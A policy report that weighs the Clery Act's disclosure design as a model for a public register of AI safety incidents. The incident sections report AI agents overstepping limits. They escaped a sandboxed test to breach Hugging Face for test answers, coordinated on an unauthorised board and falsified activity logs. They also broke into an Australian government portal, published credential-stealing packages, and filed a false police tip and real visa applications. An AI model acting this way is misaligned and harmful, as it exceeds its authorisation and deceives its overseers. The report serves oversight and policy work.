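# The Clery Act as a model for a public register of AI safety incidents

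## What the Clery Act requires of colleges

The Clery Act, a United States federal law passed in 1990, requires colleges that take part in federal student aid programmes to publish their campus crime statistics and safety policies each year. They must also warn students and staff when a reported crime leaves a continuing threat. The law penalises colleges that fail to make these disclosures, but it sets no limit on how much crime a campus may have. This makes it a possible model for a public register of safety incidents at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

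### From a murder at Lehigh to a federal law

The law began with the murder of Jeanne Clery, a first-year student at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, on 5 April 1986. Another Lehigh student, whom she did not know, reached her dormitory room through several propped-open doors and raped and murdered her. *The Clery Act* (Gregory and Janosik, 2002) describes the date as one that changed everything for many people in higher education. Her parents, Connie and Howard Clery, then discovered that students had never heard about 38 violent crimes on the campus in the three years before her death, according to the University of Texas at El Paso's page on the *Jeanne Clery Act*.

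Barnard College (2026), where Connie Clery had studied, wrote after her death in June 2026 that the couple thought the failure to report crimes might have contributed to the murder at least as much as the propped doors. The Clerys pressed for a law requiring colleges to report crimes, rather than one setting rules for building security, so that families could, as Lehigh University now puts it, make sound decisions about safety.

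In 1987 they founded a nonprofit, Security On Campus, now the Clery Center. The following year, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring its colleges to give all students and employees an annual document with three years of crime statistics and a description of safety policies. *Modernizing Campus Accountability* (Putrim, 2026) identifies this state law as the basis for the federal one, which President George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990.

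Congress gave its reasons at the start of the *Student Right-To-Know and Campus Security Act* (1990). Of some 8,000 institutions in the federal aid programmes, only 352 voluntarily reported crime figures directly to the Federal Bureau of Investigation's national crime count. Others reported through local police or state agencies, in a form that did not separate campus crime from crime in the surrounding town. Several states had passed or were considering their own laws, with differing standards. Congress concluded that students and employees should know how much crime there was on campus, and that applicants and their parents should be able to find out. The Act thus treated campus crime as consumer information for prospective students, and its other half made colleges publish their graduation rates on much the same reasoning.

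The Student Press Law Center's *Student media guide to the Clery Act* (2010) attributes the law's poor start to real confusion about what it required and to some officials' continued efforts to keep campus crime secret. Critics also accused the Department of Education of lax enforcement. Congress responded by substantially revising the law in 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Clery Act* (2014) describes. The revision named the law after Jeanne Clery, added arson and negligent manslaughter to the statistics, and extended the count to public property next to campus and to off-campus college buildings. It also introduced the public crime log and required colleges to send their figures to the Department every year, where the 1990 text had required this only when the Department asked.

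Other amendments were narrower. In 1992 Congress required colleges to have policies protecting the rights of sexual assault survivors, and in 2000 it required them to give notice of where to find the state's register of sex offenders. It added emergency procedures, fire safety reports and further categories of hate crime in 2008, and domestic violence, dating violence and stalking in 2013. The original law named six offences and three kinds of arrest. *A President's Guide to the Clery Act* (American Council on Education, 2023) lists 21 reportable crimes.

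The latest addition is hazing, roughly the risky or abusive treatment of people who want to join a student organisation or stay in it, whether or not they agree to take part. President Joe Biden signed the Stop Campus Hazing Act, *Public Law 118–173* (2024), on 23 December 2024, and colleges must include hazing incidents in their 2026 reports, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also created a separate public report that names each recognised student organisation the college has found responsible for hazing, whereas the crime statistics identify neither victims nor accused. Congress renamed the law again, as the Jeanne Clery Campus Safety Act, but most people still call it the Clery Act.

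### The duties in order

The text now stands in the U.S. Code under the heading *Institutional and financial assistance information for students*. Leaving aside its many rules on written policies, it gives a college six main duties:

1. The college collects reports of crimes from local police and from its own campus security authorities, the people (a campus police officer, a dean, a coach) whose knowledge of a reported crime obliges the college to count it.
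2. If the college has a police or security department, that department enters every crime reported to it in a daily crime log and opens the entry to the public within two business days.
3. By 1 October each year the college publishes an annual security report, which contains its safety policies and three calendar years of crime statistics.
4. It sends those statistics to the Department of Education, which makes them available to the public.
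5. It issues a timely warning to the campus when a reported crime of a kind that the Act lists poses a serious or continuing threat.
6. It issues an emergency notification as soon as it confirms an immediate threat to health or safety on the campus, whether or not the cause is a crime.

The log and the annual report overlap, but they serve different readers. The log gives the nature, date and general location of every reported crime, including kinds that the annual statistics omit. The annual report gives only numbers for the listed crimes, in standard categories, so parents can compare colleges. A burglary in January 2025 need not appear in an annual report until October 2026, 21 months later, so the log and the warnings are more useful to people living on campus.

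### Disclosure in place of prohibition

The 1990 Act required each college to certify that it had a campus security policy, but left most of the policy's content to the college. It did not make federal funding depend on keeping assaults below a ceiling, and it expressly ruled out federal security standards. Nothing in the Act authorises the Secretary of Education to require "particular policies, procedures, or practices" on campus crime or security, and that provision is still in the statute. The Department may identify and publicise exemplary practices, but only as advice. According to the Office of Justice Programs summary, an early compliance guide described the law as recognising institutional autonomy.

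The Act also does not give crime victims grounds to sue. It creates no civil liability and sets no standard of care, the legal measure of how careful an institution has to be.

The law punishes colleges for missing or false reports. A college that had forty burglaries in a year and published that number would comply, while one that had two and published one would not, even though most parents would rather send a child to the second. The sanctions are mainly fines, but in extreme cases a college can lose federal student aid.

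Such a law is meant to encourage colleges to improve security by making them publish information about their campuses that applicants cannot see for themselves. Once it is published, some applicants may go elsewhere, students may take more care at night, and reporters may start asking questions. A college that expects this has a reason to improve security before the next report comes out. Officials do not have to define a safe campus, which would be hard to do for both a rural college and a city university.

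The Clery Act sets no ceiling on crime. If it did, every honest report would bring a college closer to government punishment, and the easiest way to stay below the ceiling would be to stop asking about crimes. Colleges still have some incentive to collect fewer reports, since readers may well avoid a college with high numbers even when the numbers are high because the college is good at collecting reports.

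The system therefore depends on those readers, particularly the press. At a hearing on the Act, *Senate Hearing 109-590*, the presiding senator said that local universities had been reporting very little crime, and that they amended their reports once the *Philadelphia Inquirer* began to investigate. The design worked in that outsiders caught the problem, but they did so only after the universities had published poor figures, and only because a newspaper had the staff and interest to check. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, tells their presidents to expect such attention, since journalists who want current information usually turn to the crime log first.

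A law that relies on public reaction cannot control what that reaction will be. Gregory and Janosik describe a dispute in 2000 over a ranking by the news site APBnews.com, which listed historically black colleges as five of the seven most dangerous campuses in the country. Terry Hartle of the American Council on Education called the ranking little more than racial profiling. A spokeswoman for the Clerys' organisation thought it could be useful to parents, but warned them not to rely on it alone. Whether ordinary applicants read the figures, and whether publishing them reduces crime, are separate empirical questions.

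Disclosure requires detailed regulation because numbers from thousands of colleges are comparable only if everyone counts the same way. The counting instructions had grown to 265 pages by 2016. In 2020 the Department of Education replaced them with a 13-page appendix, saying that earlier guidance had gone beyond what the law strictly required. The American Council on Education's understanding in 2023 was that federal investigators were still using the long version.

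The Clery Act's requirements now go well beyond reporting, as the American Council on Education says. A college must publish a policy stating, among other things, that its disciplinary proceedings for sexual assault will be prompt, fair and impartial, and that the officials in charge receive annual training. This is formally still disclosure, but a college that has to publish a policy with a given content more or less has to adopt it. The simpler version of 1990 and 1998, in which the government requires a truthful account and leaves the response to others, is of most interest as a model.

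Even the plainest disclosure law would produce statistics only after the harm had occurred. A society can accept that for burglaries, because there will be more of them and next year's students can learn from this year's count. This works much less well for events so severe that even one would be intolerable, where a disclosure law could at best supplement rules that prohibit or prevent them.

### The same design with a different reporter

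Applying the design to AI requires a few definitions. An **AI incident** is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as a model under test breaking into another company's computers. A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the same model trying to break out and being stopped by a firewall. Only some definitions of an AI incident include near misses. A **frontier developer** is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though each law defines the term differently. A **public register** is an official record of incidents that anyone can read and that names the organisations reporting them. The online crime statistics that the Department of Education describes on its *Campus Security* page already work as a public register for colleges.

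No published proposal appears to use the Clery Act as a model for reporting by AI companies, so this report considers part by part whether the Act's design would work for them, from the choice of reporters to the effects of publication. Some parts, such as the annual report, look easy to transfer. Others depend on facts about colleges. Most campus crimes are committed by individuals, and many have a victim who can go to the police whether or not the college cooperates. An AI company would be reporting failures of its own product, including some that nobody outside the company had noticed, while competing for customers with the other companies on the register.

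In 2026 the public learned of several AI incidents from company disclosures, from organisations that AI models had breached and from outside researchers. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, a few weeks after OpenAI had disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but California's did not cover the OpenAI breach (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

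## Who must report, and to whom

The Clery Act applies to every institution that takes part in the student aid programmes of the Higher Education Act of 1965, which grant or lend students federal money for college. To join, a college signs an agreement with the Department of Education that requires it to comply with the Clery Act. Nearly all colleges sign, since few could fill their places with students who need no federal aid. Hillsdale College in Michigan is one of a handful that refuse the money, so it does not have to publish an annual security report.

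A college is covered if its students can use federal aid there, so there is no need to define a dangerous campus or a large one. A college with 400 students and a university with 60,000 both owe an annual report and send their figures to the same department. The one notable exemption is for foreign colleges, even those where American students pay with federal loans.

As a last resort, the Department can also end a college's participation in student aid. Most colleges would struggle to survive that, so the threat is serious, but officials will also hesitate to carry it out.

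### What could take the place of student aid

No federal programme pays for AI in the way that student aid pays for tuition, so a reporting duty for AI companies needs another source of leverage, such as state law, government contracts or access to a market.

A state law binds companies directly, so a company cannot avoid it by turning down a benefit, as Hillsdale avoids the Clery Act. California's law is especially important because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. However, Congress can override state laws.

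Government contracts are closest to student aid in form. A federal agency could require incident reporting in any contract to buy AI services, and a company that wanted the contract would have to accept. But an AI company that gave up federal contracts would lose only one customer, though a large one, whereas a college that left the aid programmes would lose the aid many of its students use to pay. Developers that don't sell to the government would not have to report, although their reports would be as important to a register as anyone else's.

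From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file there. This requirement resembles the agreement that a college signs, but a developer has much less to lose. The penalty for operating without the statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

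The European Union has a much bigger market to withhold, and its AI Act binds companies from anywhere that sell there. But what a company tells European regulators need not reach anyone else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument that AI companies can limit their compliance to Europe more easily than they could under European privacy law. Privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, after which it made little sense to run a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe alone. The paper also cites the opposing view, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and so take effect wherever it is sold. Even if that is right, an incident report is a document, and a company can send it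 to only one regulator.

Of these, state law currently binds American developers most firmly, followed by access to the European market. Neither is as reliable as student aid, which has kept nearly every college under the same rule for more than three decades.

### Who is covered now

Three American states and the EU have enacted reporting duties that apply to the companies building the most capable models. The EU has another reporting duty for **high-risk AI systems**, which are systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, or as safety components of regulated products.

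| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same threshold | Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above the same threshold | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 |
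| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |

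The dates for high-risk systems are the later ones set by an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026. California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework as well, but developers must report incidents whatever their revenue, so a start-up that had trained one very large model and sold nothing would still have to report them.

Every recipient in the table is a government body. The AI laws were designed to inform officials, whereas the Clery Act is meant mainly to inform the public, partly through the Department of Education. Regardless of how much of each report officials release, none of the AI laws creates a public register in the sense used here.

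The number of recipients also creates a practical difficulty. In 2027 a single serious failure could oblige a developer to report to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, under definitions that do not match. Anyone compiling a register from those reports would have to work out which ones described the same event. The Clery Act mostly avoids this problem because a college counts only crimes that happened on or beside its own property. An AI incident may have no obvious location, so a register would need a common identifier for each event, or a single office that received every report first.

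European coverage is also less certain for models that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act essentially applies to models placed on the EU market, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, analysed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. An OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI regards Sol's involvement as the more natural trigger for the European reporting duty. Once Sol had brought the incident within the Act, the report had to cover the internal model as well.

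OpenAI reported that breach to the AI Office, but it did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. On a narrow reading of the Act, a company could choose not to report incidents that involved only internal models, even though these are often its newest and least tested.

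### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The three state laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would take just under four months to reach the threshold. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer.

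Legislators had good reasons to use training computation as the measure. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. A test of dangerous capability would be closer to what legislators care about, but a company would have to build the model to find out whether it was covered, and could then dispute the result.

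But the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps changing. If better methods cut it to a third each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year would have an equally capable successor the next year that took only about 0.7 × 10^26 and fell outside the law.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. This matters for enforcement because it means that only the developer can reliably tell which models the law covers.

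The OpenAI breach raises the same problem. California's law requires a report only when an incident involves a frontier model, and it is unclear from public information whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach had crossed the threshold to count as one, according to LawAI.

LawAI proposes to fix this by attaching the duty to the developer. A company that qualifies as a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models (general-purpose models that other products are built on), whether released, internal or still in training. The proposal is one of several amendments LawAI has recommended in response to Executive Order N-9-26, which directs California's Government Operations Agency to suggest changes to the law.

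The Clery Act already places the reporting duty on the college, so a covered college must report crime figures for its small residence halls as well as its large ones. Placing the duty on the AI company instead of on each model would also remove the incentive that companies have under the present rule to keep a risky model just below the threshold.

Placing the duty on the company rather than on each model would still require a threshold to define which companies are frontier developers. Under California's definition, a frontier developer has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. Such a company would have to report on its smaller models too, but a newcomer that reached the same capability with less compute would not have to report at all. The EU has a partial answer, since its AI Office can designate a model below the European threshold or exempt one above it. This gives officials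 flexibility but makes it less certain who must report. The threshold could also be based on spending on AI development, which is harder to reduce than the size of any one training run.

A threshold could also use a measure of what a model has learned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits on the pace of development based partly on **pretraining loss**, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Efficiency gains would not undermine this measure in the same way, because a better training method also lowers the loss. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. They were discussing when to slow development, but a reporting threshold based on loss would have the same gap.

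The best available rule for a register is probably to place the duty on the whole company, which could qualify through its computation, its spending or official designation. This would be less simple than the Clery Act's student aid test, but less likely to become outdated.

### Companies that use other companies' models

Many AI incidents will happen at companies that have never trained a large model. A bank might build a customer service agent on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, connect the agent to its payment system, and find that it has sent money to the wrong accounts. The bank is a **deployer**, a business that uses someone else's model. The three state laws require developers to report, so they would not require the bank to report the incident, and the developer might never learn of it.

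The number of such businesses is growing quickly. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant to operate in unconstrained environments. They argue that a threshold based on computation cannot account for agents. A weaker model with access to a company's email and bank account may do more damage than a stronger one that can only answer questions, so Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it works.

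Many countries that host no frontier developer have the opposite gap. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that reporting duties mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, online platforms and firms already under supervision. Governments had borrowed reporting channels from older laws that already covered such businesses. Their governments might therefore hear about the bank's lost payments but not about a fault in the model that every bank was using. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law.

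The EU AI Act links the two, at least on paper. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty also takes effect on the later dates. For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to tell deployers and users how to report incidents.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. A model's **weights** are the numbers it acquired in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model runs it on servers that it controls or rents, and can examine the records. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for copies that other people run. Similarly, the Clery Act does not require a college to count crimes that its graduates commit in other cities, and the college could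 not do so.

Matias and Zhang give an example from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the owners of infected machines would be the first to know, and the model's developer could report only what it read in the news.

Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies through which a model reaches its users, but this would be costly. The Clery Act applies to several thousand colleges, and small ones find it onerous. A similar duty on every business that uses an AI agent would reach far more organisations, many with no one qualified to tell a model failure from a mistake in their own software. Matias and Zhang accept that cost matters and call for infrastructure that makes reporting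 cheaper.

A workable rule might require reports from developers and from large deployers in fields such as banking and health care, and give everyone else a simple channel for voluntary reports. Developers of closed models could also require business customers, by contract, to notify them of incidents. Those customers would then act somewhat like a college's campus security authorities. This would not work for open-weight models, so the register would have to rely on deployers, victims and security researchers to report incidents involving them.

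### The federal position in December 2026

No federal statute requires AI developers as such to report AI incidents, but the White House has asked for reports. In late September 2026 it issued an executive order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six frontier developers are part of the accord. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry it out, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

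In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The model had been unable to load a practice copy of a government form and had found the real one on a State Department website. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this prompted the task force's first action. The force told developers to report incidents with their models without delay and to repair any damage promptly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the force as saying, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

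There was no settled way to comply with the demand when it was made. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to notify federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. The guidance includes channels for sharing information with all three.

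The demand is therefore weaker than it sounds. The companies in the accord have reasons to cooperate, including the hope of winning government business, but without a statute it is unclear what the force could do to a developer that did not report. A later administration could also drop the arrangement. The Clery Act has outlasted several changes of government because Congress wrote it into law.

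At least two bills introduced in Congress would do the same for AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to report certain incidents to the Department of Commerce, which would forward the most serious ones to Congress, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Moran kept the bill narrow because he thought a reporting duty alone might pass more easily than a broad AI law.

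The FRONTIER Act is much broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other sponsors. Regardless of revenue, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce. Audits and other heavier duties would depend on revenue and AI development spending. The bill would also create a public federal list of the larger developers, which would show who is covered almost as clearly as participation in student aid programs does for colleges. The list would not include incidents.

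In exchange, the bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the rule of **pre-emption**, a valid federal law can override state laws on the same subject. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. An earlier draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June, would have suspended a wider range of state rules on AI development for three years.

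The sponsors argue that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress made a similar complaint about state campus crime laws in 1990. The argument is a good one for a register, because reports to one department under one definition are much easier to compare. According to PYMNTS, critics of pre-emption have warned that restricting state regulation before Congress has its own safeguards could reduce oversight where the states have moved faster.

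The FRONTIER Act lends some support to that warning. The bill as introduced does not make pre-emption depend on the survival of the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, for example on free speech grounds, the state laws could remain pre-empted with nothing to replace them. A sentence making pre-emption conditional on the federal duties would fix this, and without it the bill is risky for anyone who mainly wants incidents reported.

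Neither bill appears to have come close to passing. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed that bill as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard could follow. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January.

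## What counts as one incident

A company that must report incidents needs to know which events to report and how many incidents each one counts as. Colleges have had detailed answers to both questions for decades.

### How colleges count crimes

Under the Clery Act, a college counts only the crimes on a closed list, which includes robbery, aggravated assault, burglary and arson. Each offence has a fixed definition, usually the FBI's. Burglary, for instance, means entering a building unlawfully to steal or commit another serious crime. If a stranger enters a student's room and takes a laptop, the college counts a burglary, but it doesn't count the theft of a laptop from a library table, because theft is not on the list.

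The crime must also have happened in one of four kinds of place: on the campus, in student housing on the campus (a subset that colleges report separately), in off-campus property that the college or a recognised student organisation controls, or on public property in or next to the campus, such as a pavement. A robbery a few streets away does not count, even if the robber and the victim are both students.

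Colleges count reported crimes without waiting for convictions. A burglary goes into the statistics when someone reports it in good faith to the police or a campus security authority, and it stays there even if a jury later acquits the suspect. The college counts it in the year it was reported, even if it happened earlier. The college can remove a report only if sworn police officers investigate it fully and find it false or baseless, and it must publish how many reports it removed. A dean who doubts a student's account cannot remove the report. This restriction is useful because the dean works for the college that the figure would embarrass.

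When one event involves several offences, the college usually counts only the most serious. If a burglar breaks into a room and beats the occupant with a bat, the college adds one aggravated assault to the year's figures and no burglary. There are exceptions. For example, the college always counts arson, and it counts both crimes if a killer also rapes the victim.

The number of victims affects the count for only some offences. If a man stabs three students, the college counts three aggravated assaults, but if he robs the same three together, it counts one robbery. Stalking, which by definition involves repeated acts, counts once for the whole course of conduct, so forty threatening messages from one person make one stalking. If the messages continue into a new year and the victim reports them again, the college counts the stalking again for that year. These conventions work because every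 college uses the same ones, though one could argue for others.

A closed list can miss most of what happens, however. A survey of just over 3,400 students in the 1993–94 academic year found that the most common offences against them were theft, threats, harassment and vandalism. The Act did not require statistics on any of these. The researchers concluded that the official figures understated how much campus crime there was and, by covering only the graver offences, exaggerated how serious it was. Congress has since added theft, intimidation and vandalism, but only where prejudice against a group motivates them, so a laptop stolen from the library for any other reason still appears only in the crime log.

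### Definitions in AI laws and guidance

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a **critical safety incident**. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its four categories, which amount to the following:

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authority, by accessing, changing or copying them, and death or bodily injury results.
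2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

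Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before the legislature adopted California's wording.

The EU's definition of a **serious incident** also depends on harm. An incident qualifies only if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and then reused it for general-purpose models. As LawAI points out, "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission has tried to fix this by adding serious cybersecurity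 breaches related to a model in its guidelines. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the law, but they do not bind companies or courts.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an incident more broadly, with no minimum severity. Its definition covers any injury, any disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It requires actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm.

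*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, takes a different approach. It defines a **control incident** as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. An occurrence can count even if no one outside the company is affected. A **control near miss** is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

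"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, for instance by hiding commands in a web page the agent reads. The agencies explain that a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. The same event can be both.

### Five cases from 2026

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems with packages. LawAI puts the number in the hundreds, while Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that researchers counted 2,000. OpenAI says the tasks it had given the agents were benign.

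Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The government found that the agent had not accessed any personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called it the first known case of an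 AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the government's computer systems.

The breach of Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable internal one, in an environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. About 1,200 agents were involved in some way, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. They coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates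 AI models. OpenAI reported that the agents also broke into parts of its own research infrastructure.

Anthropic's two cases did much less damage. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as Anthropic had asked. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there saying it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam and went no further, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

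The other case is the 20 visa applications to the State Department. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's model filed one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal.

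### Which definitions cover them

| Case | Critical safety incident (three states) | Serious incident (EU) | Control incident (federal guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | Probably not | Unclear; OpenAI did not report it | Yes |
| Australian health portal | Probably not | Unclear; OpenAI has not said whether it reported it | Yes |
| Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Yes, on the Commission's reading; OpenAI reported it | Yes |
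| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Yes, if they were "significant" |

Nobody died or was injured in any of the five cases, and none caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category in the state laws could apply. Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against each part of that category.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI has since noted that some agents falsified the records of their own activity, which makes deception much easier to argue. Arnold and Llerena also thought the breach arguably fell outside the exception for tests designed to bring out deception, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

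The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. That is a defensible reading of the statute. But if 700 agents can break into another company without the developer having to report it to anyone, the definition is too narrow for a public register.

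The European answer is better but easier to challenge. The Commission's guidelines list a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment as an example of a serious breach. LawAI infers from this that a model can be the attacker as well as the target, so the guidelines arguably cover the Hugging Face incident. A company could still argue in court that no physical property was damaged.

The OECD definition has no severity threshold, so the three OpenAI cases could qualify if harm to property includes the cost of cleaning up a computer system. The visa applications and the police tip would be hard to include, since no one processed or acted on them.

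The federal definition covers the most cases. Hoefer considers the visa applications a good example of a control incident, because the model crossed from a practice environment into a real government process without anyone having hacked it. The false tip is more doubtful. Anthropic had asked the model to perform tasks on web pages chosen at random, and filling in a form is such a task. Whether the action was uninstructed depends on whether the company had implicitly ruled out sending false information to the police. Presumably it had, but a definition that depends on implicit instructions leaves the developer to decide afterwards what its instructions meant.

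### How many incidents is that?

Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure count as one incident or many. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident because there was one operation, two because there were two models, or about 700 because that many agents took part. The federal definition suggests one, since it refers to an occurrence with "one or more" agents.

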